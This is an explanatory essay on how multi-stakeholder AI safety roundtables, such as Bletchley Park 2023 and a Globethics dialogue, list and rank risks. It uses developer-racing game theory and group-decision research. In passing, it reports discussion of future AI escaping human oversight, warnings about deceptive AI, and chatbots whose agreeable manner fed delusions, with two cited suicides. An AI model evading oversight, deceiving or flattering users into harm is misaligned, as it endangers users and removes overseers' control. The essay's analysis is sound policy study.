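# How multi-stakeholder roundtables identify and rank AI safety risks, and whether they change behaviour

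## Why AI risk is a shared problem and what a roundtable is meant to do

AI safety roundtables bring together people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society groups to discuss which harms from AI deserve the most attention and who should address them. The best-known early ones took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety. Later ones have ranged from closed sessions among officials to large drafting exercises.

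A roundtable is a discussion among invited participants that ends in some record of what they said or agreed. One example is the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which drew more than 100 people to Singapore for two days in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the research priorities on which they broadly agreed. A process is multi-stakeholder when at least two of four groups (governments, companies, researchers and civil society) have a say in the result. The Singapore meeting was multi-stakeholder because participants could comment on successive drafts, and its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, the British and Korean government AI institutes, universities and non-profit groups. They took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their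 employers to anything.

In most industries, buyers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make their products safe without competitors having to meet. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, argues that these reasons are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how dangerous a complex model is, and sometimes the developer cannot either. Much of the harm falls on people who bought nothing. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to very large disasters. Testing delays release, which matters more if the first company to market gains a lasting lead. A developer that cuts its testing to move ahead gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Much of the pressure to cut testing disappears if there is no first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues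 concede that late entrants often do better.

The result is a collective action problem: each party acts in its own interest, and together they produce an outcome worse for all of them than one they could have reached jointly. The September 2026 debate over slowing AI development is an example. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace and other company leaders voiced support, but each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead if it slows down, a difficulty described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Experts also see this sort of competition as a serious danger in itself: it was among the five most severe of 24 AI risks in the survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

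Some collective action problems benefit people outside the group. A price war, for example, hurts the companies in it but helps their customers, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. Cooperation on AI safety therefore has to be narrower than an agreement to stop competing. Developers can agree on a minimum level of testing and still compete on everything else.

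A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published method for detecting whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon comes close. Every developer can use it, and it protects even people who have never heard of it, so each developer would like somebody else to pay for it. Participants in an international dialogue in Venice, whose statement appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, wanted governments to treat all of AI safety as a public good. That is probably too broad, because a company can sell some safety benefits, such as reliability, to its own customers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats whether and how the label fits as an open question, and compares AI safety with climate change, nuclear safety and global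 health.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between restraint (say, holding a new model back until safety tests are complete) and racing. The payoffs below include everything a developer cares about, such as profit and avoiding disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
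| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither can see the other's choice before making its own. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraint earns A an average of 4*p*, because A gets 4 if B restrains and nothing if B races. Racing earns A an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. The same holds for B.

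Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. If each is confident that the other will restrain, both restrain and get 4. If each sees a 40% chance that the other will race, both race and get 2, though both would have preferred the first outcome. Economists call this game a stag hunt or assurance game. They usually call ending up in the worse stable outcome a coordination failure (Avramopoulos 2016, *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*).

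Only the developers' beliefs about each other keep them from the better outcome, so talking ought to help. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that B learns nothing when A promises restraint, because A would make that promise whatever it planned to do. Even if A intends to race, it gets 3 if B restrains and only 2 if B races. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on students in Barcelona. One of his games matches the one above, since subtracting 50 from each of his payoffs and dividing by ten gives 4, 3, 2 and 0. Without messages, pairs reached the good outcome 21% of the time. When one player could first send a written, non-binding note saying what they intended to do, pairs reached it 84% of the time.

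So people do believe such promises in a stag hunt, and mostly keep them. But in a variant with a harsher penalty for misplaced trust, Charness had senders choose their move before writing the note, and play came much closer to what happened without notes. The players were anonymous students playing for about ten dollars, so this result may well not carry over to companies. If it does, a promise is more useful before a developer has settled its plans than afterwards.

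The game changes if the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because whoever releases a much stronger model first takes most of the market. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The earlier calculation now requires *p* to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both developers race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both restrained. Talk can change what A expects B to do, but that expectation no longer affects A's best choice, and talk doesn't change the payoffs. On this simple account, a forum can solve the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma.

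Laboratory results mostly agree. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders announced that they would cooperate 79% of the time, but players cooperated in only 10% of their choices. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) found that one-way messages raised the share of pairs making matching choices in a stag hunt from 51% to 84%, as one would expect, but also raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from 22% to 40%. Letting players see a partner's previous move worked equally well in the prisoner's dilemma. The size of the temptation may explain the difference between the experiments. Cheating a cooperative partner yielded 80 instead of 70 in Duffy and Feltovich's game, and 120 instead of 90 in Charness's. "Cannot" is therefore too strong where the temptation is mild, although 60% of choices in Duffy and Feltovich's game were still uncooperative when players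 could send messages.

### Which game are AI developers in?

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence, and rejects it, arguing that racing endangers the racer too, gains less than its supporters think and provokes opponents to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier writers who call the race between states a "trust dilemma", in which mutual restraint is the rational choice for a state.

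The incentive to race depends largely on how likely disaster is, because a disaster that ruins the racer lowers the value of racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a two-player game. In each round, unsafe development earns more than safe development whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected score once the chance of ruin passes about 13%, although the incentive to choose unsafe development in any single round is unchanged.

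Fudenberg and Koh treat the matter more generally. In their model two firms choose how fast to develop, between a full stop and a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that ends the profits of both. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does. What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

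- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and universal racing is not.

With *g* = 1/2, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the boundaries fall at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, which closely resembles a stag hunt. Against a rival determined to race, a leading firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore races, although the gain is under 2% and two firms starting level at this hazard would both earn more by pacing together.

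In the low-hazard case, both firms earn more when both race, so they have no collective action problem with each other. Their racing may still be a serious problem for the public, because the only cost of disaster in the model is the firms' own lost profit. A meeting of the companies alone would then have no shared problem to solve, which seems a better reason for inviting governments and civil society than the usual appeals to inclusiveness.

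### Changing the payoffs

The pessimistic conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs staying fixed. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four are changes to the payoffs: more to gain from joint restraint, less to lose from restraining alone, less to gain from racing alone, and more to lose when everybody races. In the stag hunt above, raising the 4 to 5 or the 0 to 1, or cutting the 3 to 2 or the 2 to 1, lowers the confidence a developer needs in its rival from 2/3 to 1/2.

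Repeated dealings can rescue even the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers play it round after round, each counting the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, and each restrains until the other races and then races for good. Keeping faith is worth 4 per round. Cheating is worth 5 once and 2 per round thereafter. Restraint holds if

4/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which works out at *d* ≥ 1/3. Developers need not be very patient. They do need to notice cheating quickly, however. If it stays hidden for two rounds the cheater collects 5 twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.58.

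Fudenberg and Koh reach the same result for firms that keep their newest models private until release. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm builds before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing fails once the delay passes a certain length. They suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies would shorten the delay. Askell and colleagues caution that if AI progress is fast enough, development may resemble a single round more than a long series of rounds.

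Penalties work more directly. A fine of 2 on any developer that races while the other restrains cuts the lone racer's payoff from 5 back to 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into the stag hunt. But if inspectors catch only four in ten cheats, the expected fine is 0.8 and the lone racer still expects 4.2, so racing is still the better choice.

Talk still matters because racing forever is also stable in the repeated game, so each developer has to believe that the other will start by restraining. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that groups of four almost never cooperated in silence but nearly always did once they could communicate explicitly. Participants struggled to coordinate even with communication when the future mattered only just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Talk seems to help people reach the better outcome when incentives already support it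 comfortably. A roundtable cannot fine anybody, but its participants can agree to admit inspectors or ask a legislature for penalties.

Developers can also change each other's minds about the payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that some collective action problems rest on mistaken beliefs about what cooperating and defecting would bring. A developer that thinks disaster unlikely may value racing alone at 5, and good evidence that the danger is greater might lower that to 3. This is perhaps the best reason for rivals to list and rank risks together, though evidence that a risk is small would weaken the case for restraint.

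### From the invitation to the result

The path from a meeting to a change in the world has five steps.

1. **Convene.** A host chooses the question and the participants.
2. **List.** Their concerns become a risk map, an organised list of risks that may or may not be in order of importance.
3. **Rank.** Somebody puts the risks in order by a stated measure, such as expected severity or number of votes.
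4. **Recommend.** Participants, or the chair on their behalf, write down what they think particular parties should do.
5. **Act.** A company or government does something that it would not otherwise have done.

Few forums attempt all five. The Singapore meeting chose its topics carefully and ended with recommendations about research. Casper and Mindermann stress "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that gives little competitive advantage to whoever does it. They compare these areas to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. In the game, the payoff for racing alone on these subjects is already low.

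The word "roundtable" also gets attached to quite different things. These are the main kinds of forum:

| Kind of forum | Who takes part | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit roundtable | Ministers, company heads, invited researchers and civil society | A chair's summary, which participants have not necessarily endorsed | Bletchley Park, 2023 |
| Track II dialogue | Unofficial experts from different countries | A joint statement meant to inform official diplomacy | The Venice dialogue (Noema) |
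| Standing membership body | Organisations that have joined | Shared practices and technical reports | Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers |
| Scientific exchange | Researchers, alongside developers and officials | Research priorities | Singapore, 2026 (Casper and Mindermann) |
| Expert survey | Selected experts, answering separately | Ratings and rankings | The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues |
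| Drafting process under a law | Companies, researchers and civil society, at a public authority's invitation | A code or standard with some legal effect | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |

Participants in an expert survey never meet, so it is not strictly a roundtable, but it often supplies the ranking that a meeting lacks. Only the drafting process is backed by a statute, with a regulator and fines, which matters for the prisoner's dilemma. A membership body can expel a member that breaks its rules. The remaining kinds can use only persuasion and publicity.

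## Who is invited, and how discussion becomes a list of risks

A roundtable's list of risks depends partly on the risks themselves and partly on how the meeting is set up. The host and funder decide the scope. The invitation list determines whose knowledge is in the room, and the opening question affects which part of it people discuss. Speaking rules affect how frank they are, and a rapporteur, who writes the record, chooses what to keep. Records from two forums are detailed enough to follow most of these steps: the eight roundtables at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, and the 2025 dialogue behind Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026). Globethics is a non-profit near Geneva that works on ethics, much of it in higher education.

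### The host's scope

A host usually decides the scope of the discussion before inviting anyone. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) limited the Bletchley summit mainly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. It focused on two risks from these models, misuse (such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack) and loss of control over systems that do not share human aims. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

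Avoiding duplication is a sensible reason for a narrow scope. But it means even a serious risk can be missing from the summit's list because another organisation was handling it. Anyone who later cites the list as a guide to which risks matter most needs to know this.

A funder can have the same influence without attending. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, though the researchers state that the bank did not influence data collection, analysis or reporting. A funder could most easily affect a list at the design stage, when researchers choose which risks to ask experts about. The 24 risks in this survey came from a published catalogue, so the bank had less opportunity to influence that choice.

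### The guest list

The British government planned for about 100 participants at Bletchley. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, said that the venue was small and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 representatives came over the two days, according to the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), so the venue evidently had room for more than the planned number.

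The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) names 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies, 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations. The academic and civil society group is the largest, but universities and research institutes make up much of it, and it also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state research funder, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) pointed out that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. No trade union appears on the list.

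Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out the letter's case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, written for Connected by Data, which coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories said that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it was preoccupied with remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to discuss biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and people losing their jobs or being refused loans because of an algorithm. One signatory, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, was also on the summit's guest list.

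The government had mostly answered the letter before it appeared. Replying to an earlier complaint about which companies were coming, Clifford wrote that the summit was "narrowly focused on frontier risk", so it was right to invite the companies building the most powerful models. He added that the aim was to scrutinise those companies more closely and give the rest more freedom, according to Tech Monitor. Sunak said on 26 October that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk for the moment, but that the summit should concentrate on it because the consequences would be so serious, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. Officials also pointed to four preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, whose results were meant to inform the planning.

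Clifford's argument works only if you accept the scope. If the subject is what the next generation of models might do, the firms training them know things that a union doesn't. But the signatories objected to the subject itself, and thought the guest list and the subject reinforced each other.

There is some evidence for that in the record. The chairs' summaries of the eight tables overlap with the letter on privacy, fairness, intellectual property and the concentration of power. Apart from a call for education and skills development, they contain nothing about jobs, dismissal or working conditions. The Institute for the Future of Work complained in *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) that work was not on the formal agenda. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings Institution fellow who attended, said the main conversations left out harms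 to data labellers, who tag and sort the material on which models train. None of this proves that a union delegate would have changed the list, since the headings were already set and the delegate would have had to argue against them.

Rebecca Finlay, who chaired one of the tables, was more positive. In Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, she praised the civil society participants and the presence of governments that seldom attend AI meetings, but added that such gatherings always remind her of "who is not in the room". She welcomed the AI Fringe, a parallel programme of events supported by 25 organisations. The Fringe let more people be heard, but it had no table at Bletchley and no chair's summary.

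### The opening question

The UK government published the discussion headings more than two weeks before the summit, in *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023). Four tables were to discuss risks, and four more were to discuss who should act. A government discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI followed on 25 October. Participants therefore had a set of categories, and background reading on them, before they arrived.

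The chairs' summaries came out on the day of the discussions as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). These are the main points from the four risk tables:

| Heading fixed in advance | Chair | Main points in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian government | Models of the GPT-4 generation made attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers, and the danger would grow |
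| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Models would keep surprising their makers, and nobody can recall an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean government | Models of the day posed no existential risk, but nobody could rule it out for later ones |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Known models already threatened democracy, human rights and equality |

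Participants at the loss-of-control table discussed whether advanced AI could escape human oversight. According to Teo's summary, the systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompts, planned badly and could do little in the physical world, but future systems would probably improve on all three counts. The summary says it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evades human control, and that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. It says stronger action "may be suitable" in the near term, possibly including a pause in some aspects of frontier development, if governments could stop bad actors from getting round it. It also recommends rigorous testing in secure environments and working out which decisions people should never hand to an AI system.

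Participants at the table on society discussed present risks. Schaake's summary calls the societal risks of known frontier models "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It recommends that governments clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI before looking for new tools. It also recommends evaluating models' effects on society, including after they are in use, and giving ordinary citizens, including young people, a role in decisions about AI.

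Teo's table used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity, while Schaake's used it to mean a threat to institutions and rights. A reader who searched the summaries for the word could conclude that one table found no existential risk from current models and the other found plenty, but the two findings are compatible.

The remaining tables discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. They did not list risks, but two made points that applied across the headings. Finlay's table on national policy wanted governments to deal with existing and emerging risks together, "including misuse, loss of control, and wider societal harms". The scientists' table, under Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, warned about the concentration of power and asked for more geographical and linguistic inclusion.

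Fixed headings kept societal risks on the agenda at Bletchley. The host's introduction had singled out misuse and loss of control, but the programme gave society one of the four risk tables, and that table produced a critical summary. The fixed headings also meant that nobody could add a fifth, and the host could still give some of them priority afterwards. In its closing statement as chair, the UK government wrote that participants recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". It separately noted substantive discussion of wider societal impact. The summaries record no vote that would support this distinction, which follows the scope the government had chosen beforehand.

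### Speaking rules and the rapporteur

Many policy roundtables use the Chatham House Rule, which the London institute of that name devised in 1927. Participants may use anything they hear, but may not reveal who said it, who the speaker works for, or who else was there. The rule makes it easier for an employee of an AI company to describe a failure at work, or for a diplomat to depart from an official position.

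Leaving names out of the record helps people speak frankly, but readers cannot tell whether a concern came from one person or fifteen, or whether the person who called a risk exaggerated sells the product in question. Publishing how many people raised each point, broken down by type of employer, would mostly solve this without naming anyone.

The Bletchley summaries name only the chairs. The government described the summaries as points discussed with each chair, and published them in its role as summit host, not as statements of British policy. They appeared on the day of the discussion, so participants can have had little time to correct them, which is the usual weakness of a chair's summary.

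Amanda Horzyk was the rapporteur at the Globethics dialogue. Her report identifies speakers by role ("Former Minister", "Parliamentarian", "Industry") and indicates how much support a view had with phrases such as "one expert", "several participants" and "the room noted". These phrases can be ambiguous. For example, the report describes "consensus among several participants" that companies should not define the metrics for judging AI systems, which leaves open what the other participants thought.

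A rapporteur also decides how to treat claims made in passing. The report illustrates bias in design with the claim that "47% of women are more likely to be seriously injured" in car accidents. This misstates a finding from American crash data that women drivers wearing seat belts had 47% higher odds of severe injury than comparable men. The error doesn't weaken the argument about bias, but it shows that a published report is a record of a conversation, and that nobody has necessarily checked the claims in it.

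### The Globethics dialogue

The 2025 Global Ethics Forum in Geneva, an official preliminary event for the AI summit that India hosted in 2026, included three discussions. Globethics describes the series as Track II diplomacy, although serving diplomats took part as well as unofficial experts. The first session was about real-world AI safety risks and what to do about them. The second, "From Augmented Technology to Knowledge Decay", was about the effect of AI on knowledge and critical thinking. The third, held over dinner, was about tools for monitoring and reducing catastrophic risks.

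Delegates from 12 diplomatic missions, including those of South Africa, Bangladesh, the European Union, Jordan, Panama and China, attended the dinner with people from civil society, universities, industry and AI research. The speakers quoted from the three discussions include former ministers, parliamentarians, ambassadors, teachers, industry ethicists, an Indian technology foundation and campaigners from Latin America and Indonesia. The report does not identify any of these speakers as working for a frontier developer.

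An earlier Globethics dinner, in July 2025, had supplied two distinctions: whether an advanced AI system or a human being triggers the harm, and whether the harm belongs to the present or the future. Together they give a grid with four cells. One participant in Geneva suggested a different division, into society, rights, content and security. The report's "risk landscape snapshot" uses neither of these and has seven headings:

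- **Agenda and purpose behind AI.** Several participants thought that money was driving adoption, and one called "money, agency and control" a higher risk than bias.
- **Impact on critical thinking, culture and education.** Teachers described students who accept whatever a model gives them. Others worried about software that "corrects" Arabic dialects into the standard form.
- **Automation bias and oversight.** Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. A former minister had seen colleagues draft policy from chatbot answers, and knew of a minister who wanted to upload all of a country's financial data to get short summaries.
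- **Bias and non-representation.** The main example was the Dutch tax authority's algorithm, which flagged families with dual nationality as high-risk.
- **Digital and infrastructure gaps.** Some communities have no telephones or internet access, and data centres compete for energy and water.
- **Regulatory capture.** The term normally means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Here participants mainly had in mind influential people who steer policy with stories about imminent superintelligence.
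- **Fragmented geopolitical climate.** Diplomats discussed mistrust between states, the use of AI in nuclear command systems, and a possible treaty on autonomous weapons.

These risks are of different kinds. Bias is a harm, a fragmented geopolitical climate is a condition that makes many harms worse, and regulatory capture is a reason why nobody fixes them. Some of the most alarming material in the report has no heading of its own and is missing from the snapshot. Participants described networks of AI agents, programs that take actions by themselves, in which one agent's mistake spreads to the rest. They also discussed chatbots whose agreeable manner can feed delusions or emotional attachment, and the report cites two cases in which young people died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT.

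#### Is existential risk a distraction?

The sharpest disagreement was over artificial general intelligence and human extinction. Somebody raised Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about deceptive AI and the rapid approach of superintelligence. A policy advocate said countless devices could become lethal once combined with AI. According to the report, this argument met "major pushback from the rest of the expert community". The objectors pointed to autonomous systems already killing people in Gaza and Ukraine. Some said talk of superintelligence distracts from surveillance, transnational repression and other present human rights abuses, and helps companies avoid responsibility for them. An industry ethicist suggested that spending so much energy on hypothetical crises could itself be a catastrophic risk. Another participant said AI "is just probability" and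 is not intelligent.

The politicians seem to have been less sure. One parliamentarian asked whether the experts were seriously considering superintelligence and its links with nuclear weapons. A European foreign minister asked how to balance long-term existential risks against urgent present ones. Neither question was a statement of support, but they suggest that the participants were less united than the phrase "the rest of the expert community" implies.

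The objectors made several separate claims, and they do not stand or fall together. That a model works by calculating probabilities says little about how much damage it can do, since the agents that worried the same participants work in the same way. The claim about company motives may be true of some executives, but Hinton left Google before he began issuing his warnings, and at Bletchley the table on loss of control floated a pause in development, which would be an odd thing for developers to lobby for. (It would be less odd if the restrictions fell mainly on newcomers.)

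Researchers have tested only one of the critics' claims, that discussing catastrophic risks distracts from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about meetings, where an hour spent on one subject leaves an hour less for others. The critics may therefore have a better case about summit agendas than about newspaper headlines.

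#### No top risk, but a greatest concern

According to the report, the roundtable did not rank any single catastrophic risk as the most critical. One participant said that choosing between the risks was "almost impossible". Another said the answer depends on the user, because a healthcare company faces different risks from a ticketing company.

Three pages later, the report gives the roundtable's conclusion that education influences every other sector and "should be the area of greatest concern". This does not strictly contradict the earlier statement. Education is a sector where several risks appear and also the remedy the report most recommends, so it can be the greatest concern without being the greatest risk. But someone quoting selectively could use the report to show either that the experts refused to set priorities or that they put education first.

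The setup probably influenced the second statement. One of the three sessions was about knowledge and critical thinking from the start, the report attributes the points about education to that session in particular, and the host publishes a journal on ethics in higher education. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but bankers and police officers invited to a session on fraud might well have called fraud the greatest concern.

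### Sorting risks into a taxonomy

Researchers can also build a list without a discussion, by collecting risks that others have described and sorting them into categories. The largest such effort is the *AI Risk Repository* (2024) from Slattery and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere. They extracted every risk from published frameworks, started with an existing set of categories, and changed the categories when too many risks didn't fit. Their first edition covered 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The version that Saeri and colleagues used had 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Most of the risks fit into 24 subdomains, with an average of about 70 in each.

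The repository groups the subdomains into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and failures of AI systems themselves. Like the International AI Safety Report, it does not rank risks by importance. The number of entries in a subdomain reflects how many people have written about it.

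Sorting shows what a list leaves out. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework in their first edition mentioned only 34% of the subdomains, and the most complete one about 70%. If people with months to write miss two-thirds of the categories, a two-hour discussion will hardly do better. The Globethics snapshot can serve as an example. One rough way of sorting it is as follows:

| Heading in the Globethics snapshot | Closest subdomains in the repository |
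|---|---|
| Agenda and purpose behind AI | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; competitive dynamics |
| Critical thinking, culture and education | Overreliance; loss of human agency; devaluation of human effort |
| Automation bias and oversight | Overreliance |
| Bias and non-representation | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups |
| Digital and infrastructure gaps | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; environmental harm |
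| Regulatory capture | Governance failure |
| Fragmented geopolitical climate | Competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks |

The seven headings touch on ten of the 24 subdomains, and three of those ten appear under two headings. The missing subdomains include fraud, privacy, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The sorting also loses some meaning, since the worry about Arabic dialects ends up under discrimination or the devaluation of human effort, and neither quite describes the slow loss of a way of speaking.

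Even careful taxonomies can have overlapping categories. Two of the 24 subdomains are "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people using AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, however the harm comes about. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Each entry in the repository goes under its single best match, which prevents double counting, but two careful people could file the same entry differently. The overlap also affects comparisons between categories, because someone worried about biological weapons has grounds to rate both highly.

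Another difficulty is that the level of detail in the categories affects how much attention each risk gets. Bletchley had one heading for misuse, where the repository has three subdomains under malicious actors: large-scale disinformation and surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. Bletchley's single heading for society would cover more than half of the repository's 24 subdomains. Neither arrangement is more correct, but a risk split into three gets three places on a list and perhaps three sessions at the next meeting, while a risk grouped with a dozen others has to share one place with them. The people who draw up the categories therefore make some of the decisions usually associated with ranking.

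### What experiments show about group discussion

If roundtables are useful, it is presumably because participants know different things and can combine what they know. Psychologists have found that groups are surprisingly bad at this. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. One candidate had more good qualities than the others, and 83% of groups chose that candidate when every student received all the information.

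In another version of the experiment, each student learned all four of the best candidate's bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each student. The candidate now looked mediocre to everyone, although the four students in a group still knew all the qualities between them and only had to share them. The groups spent their time on what everyone already knew, and just 24% chose the best candidate, roughly the same share as among individual students before the discussion.

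The result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all of it. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

The situation at a roundtable is similar, although a list of AI risks has no correct answer to check against, and experts invited for their special knowledge may share it more readily than students given a sheet of facts. If only one person at the table knows how data labellers work, the harm to data labellers is the sort of information that tends to go unmentioned, or to be mentioned once and dropped. Inviting that person is necessary but may well not be enough.

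Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leans, an effect known as group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 citizens of Colorado, some from liberal Boulder and some from conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative, even in anonymous answers. Support for a climate treaty among the Colorado Springs participants fell from about 5 to about 3 on a ten-point scale. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

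This is a practical reason to worry about a one-sided guest list. Participants who all fear loss of control, or who all think it a distraction, may leave more convinced of their view. It is impossible to tell whether this happened at Bletchley or in Geneva, because neither host published participants' opinions from before and after the discussion. Short anonymous questionnaires at the start and end would have been enough to collect them.

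#### Remedies

Researchers have tried several ways of improving group discussion, with mixed success. One is to have the chair insist that the group review the facts before anyone states a preference. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989) tested this in groups of three and six students. Overall, the groups discussed 46% of the facts that every member had, but only 18% of those that only one member had. The instruction made groups discuss more facts, but most of the additional facts were ones everyone already knew. The bias towards shared facts was also worse in groups of six than in groups of three, which suggests it could be a problem for a roundtable of twenty.

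Groups in Stewart and Stasser (1995) mentioned and wrote down more of the information that only one member held when everyone was told which members were assigned as experts on which candidates. A roundtable could similarly introduce participants by what they know instead of by job title, and ask each for a risk that the others are unlikely to have come across.

Disagreement helps too. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose a job candidate, with the relevant information scattered among the members. Groups whose members all first favoured the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups that began divided did better, even when nobody's first choice was correct, apparently because they talked for longer and more thoroughly. This supports inviting both sides of the dispute over existential risk, and not treating the "pushback" in Geneva as a failure.

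People produce a longer list of risks if they write alone before they talk. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that people working separately came up with more distinct ideas than the same number working together, and attributed most of the difference to waiting for a turn to speak. Collecting written risks before the meeting takes the host little effort and records what participants thought before they heard from a minister.

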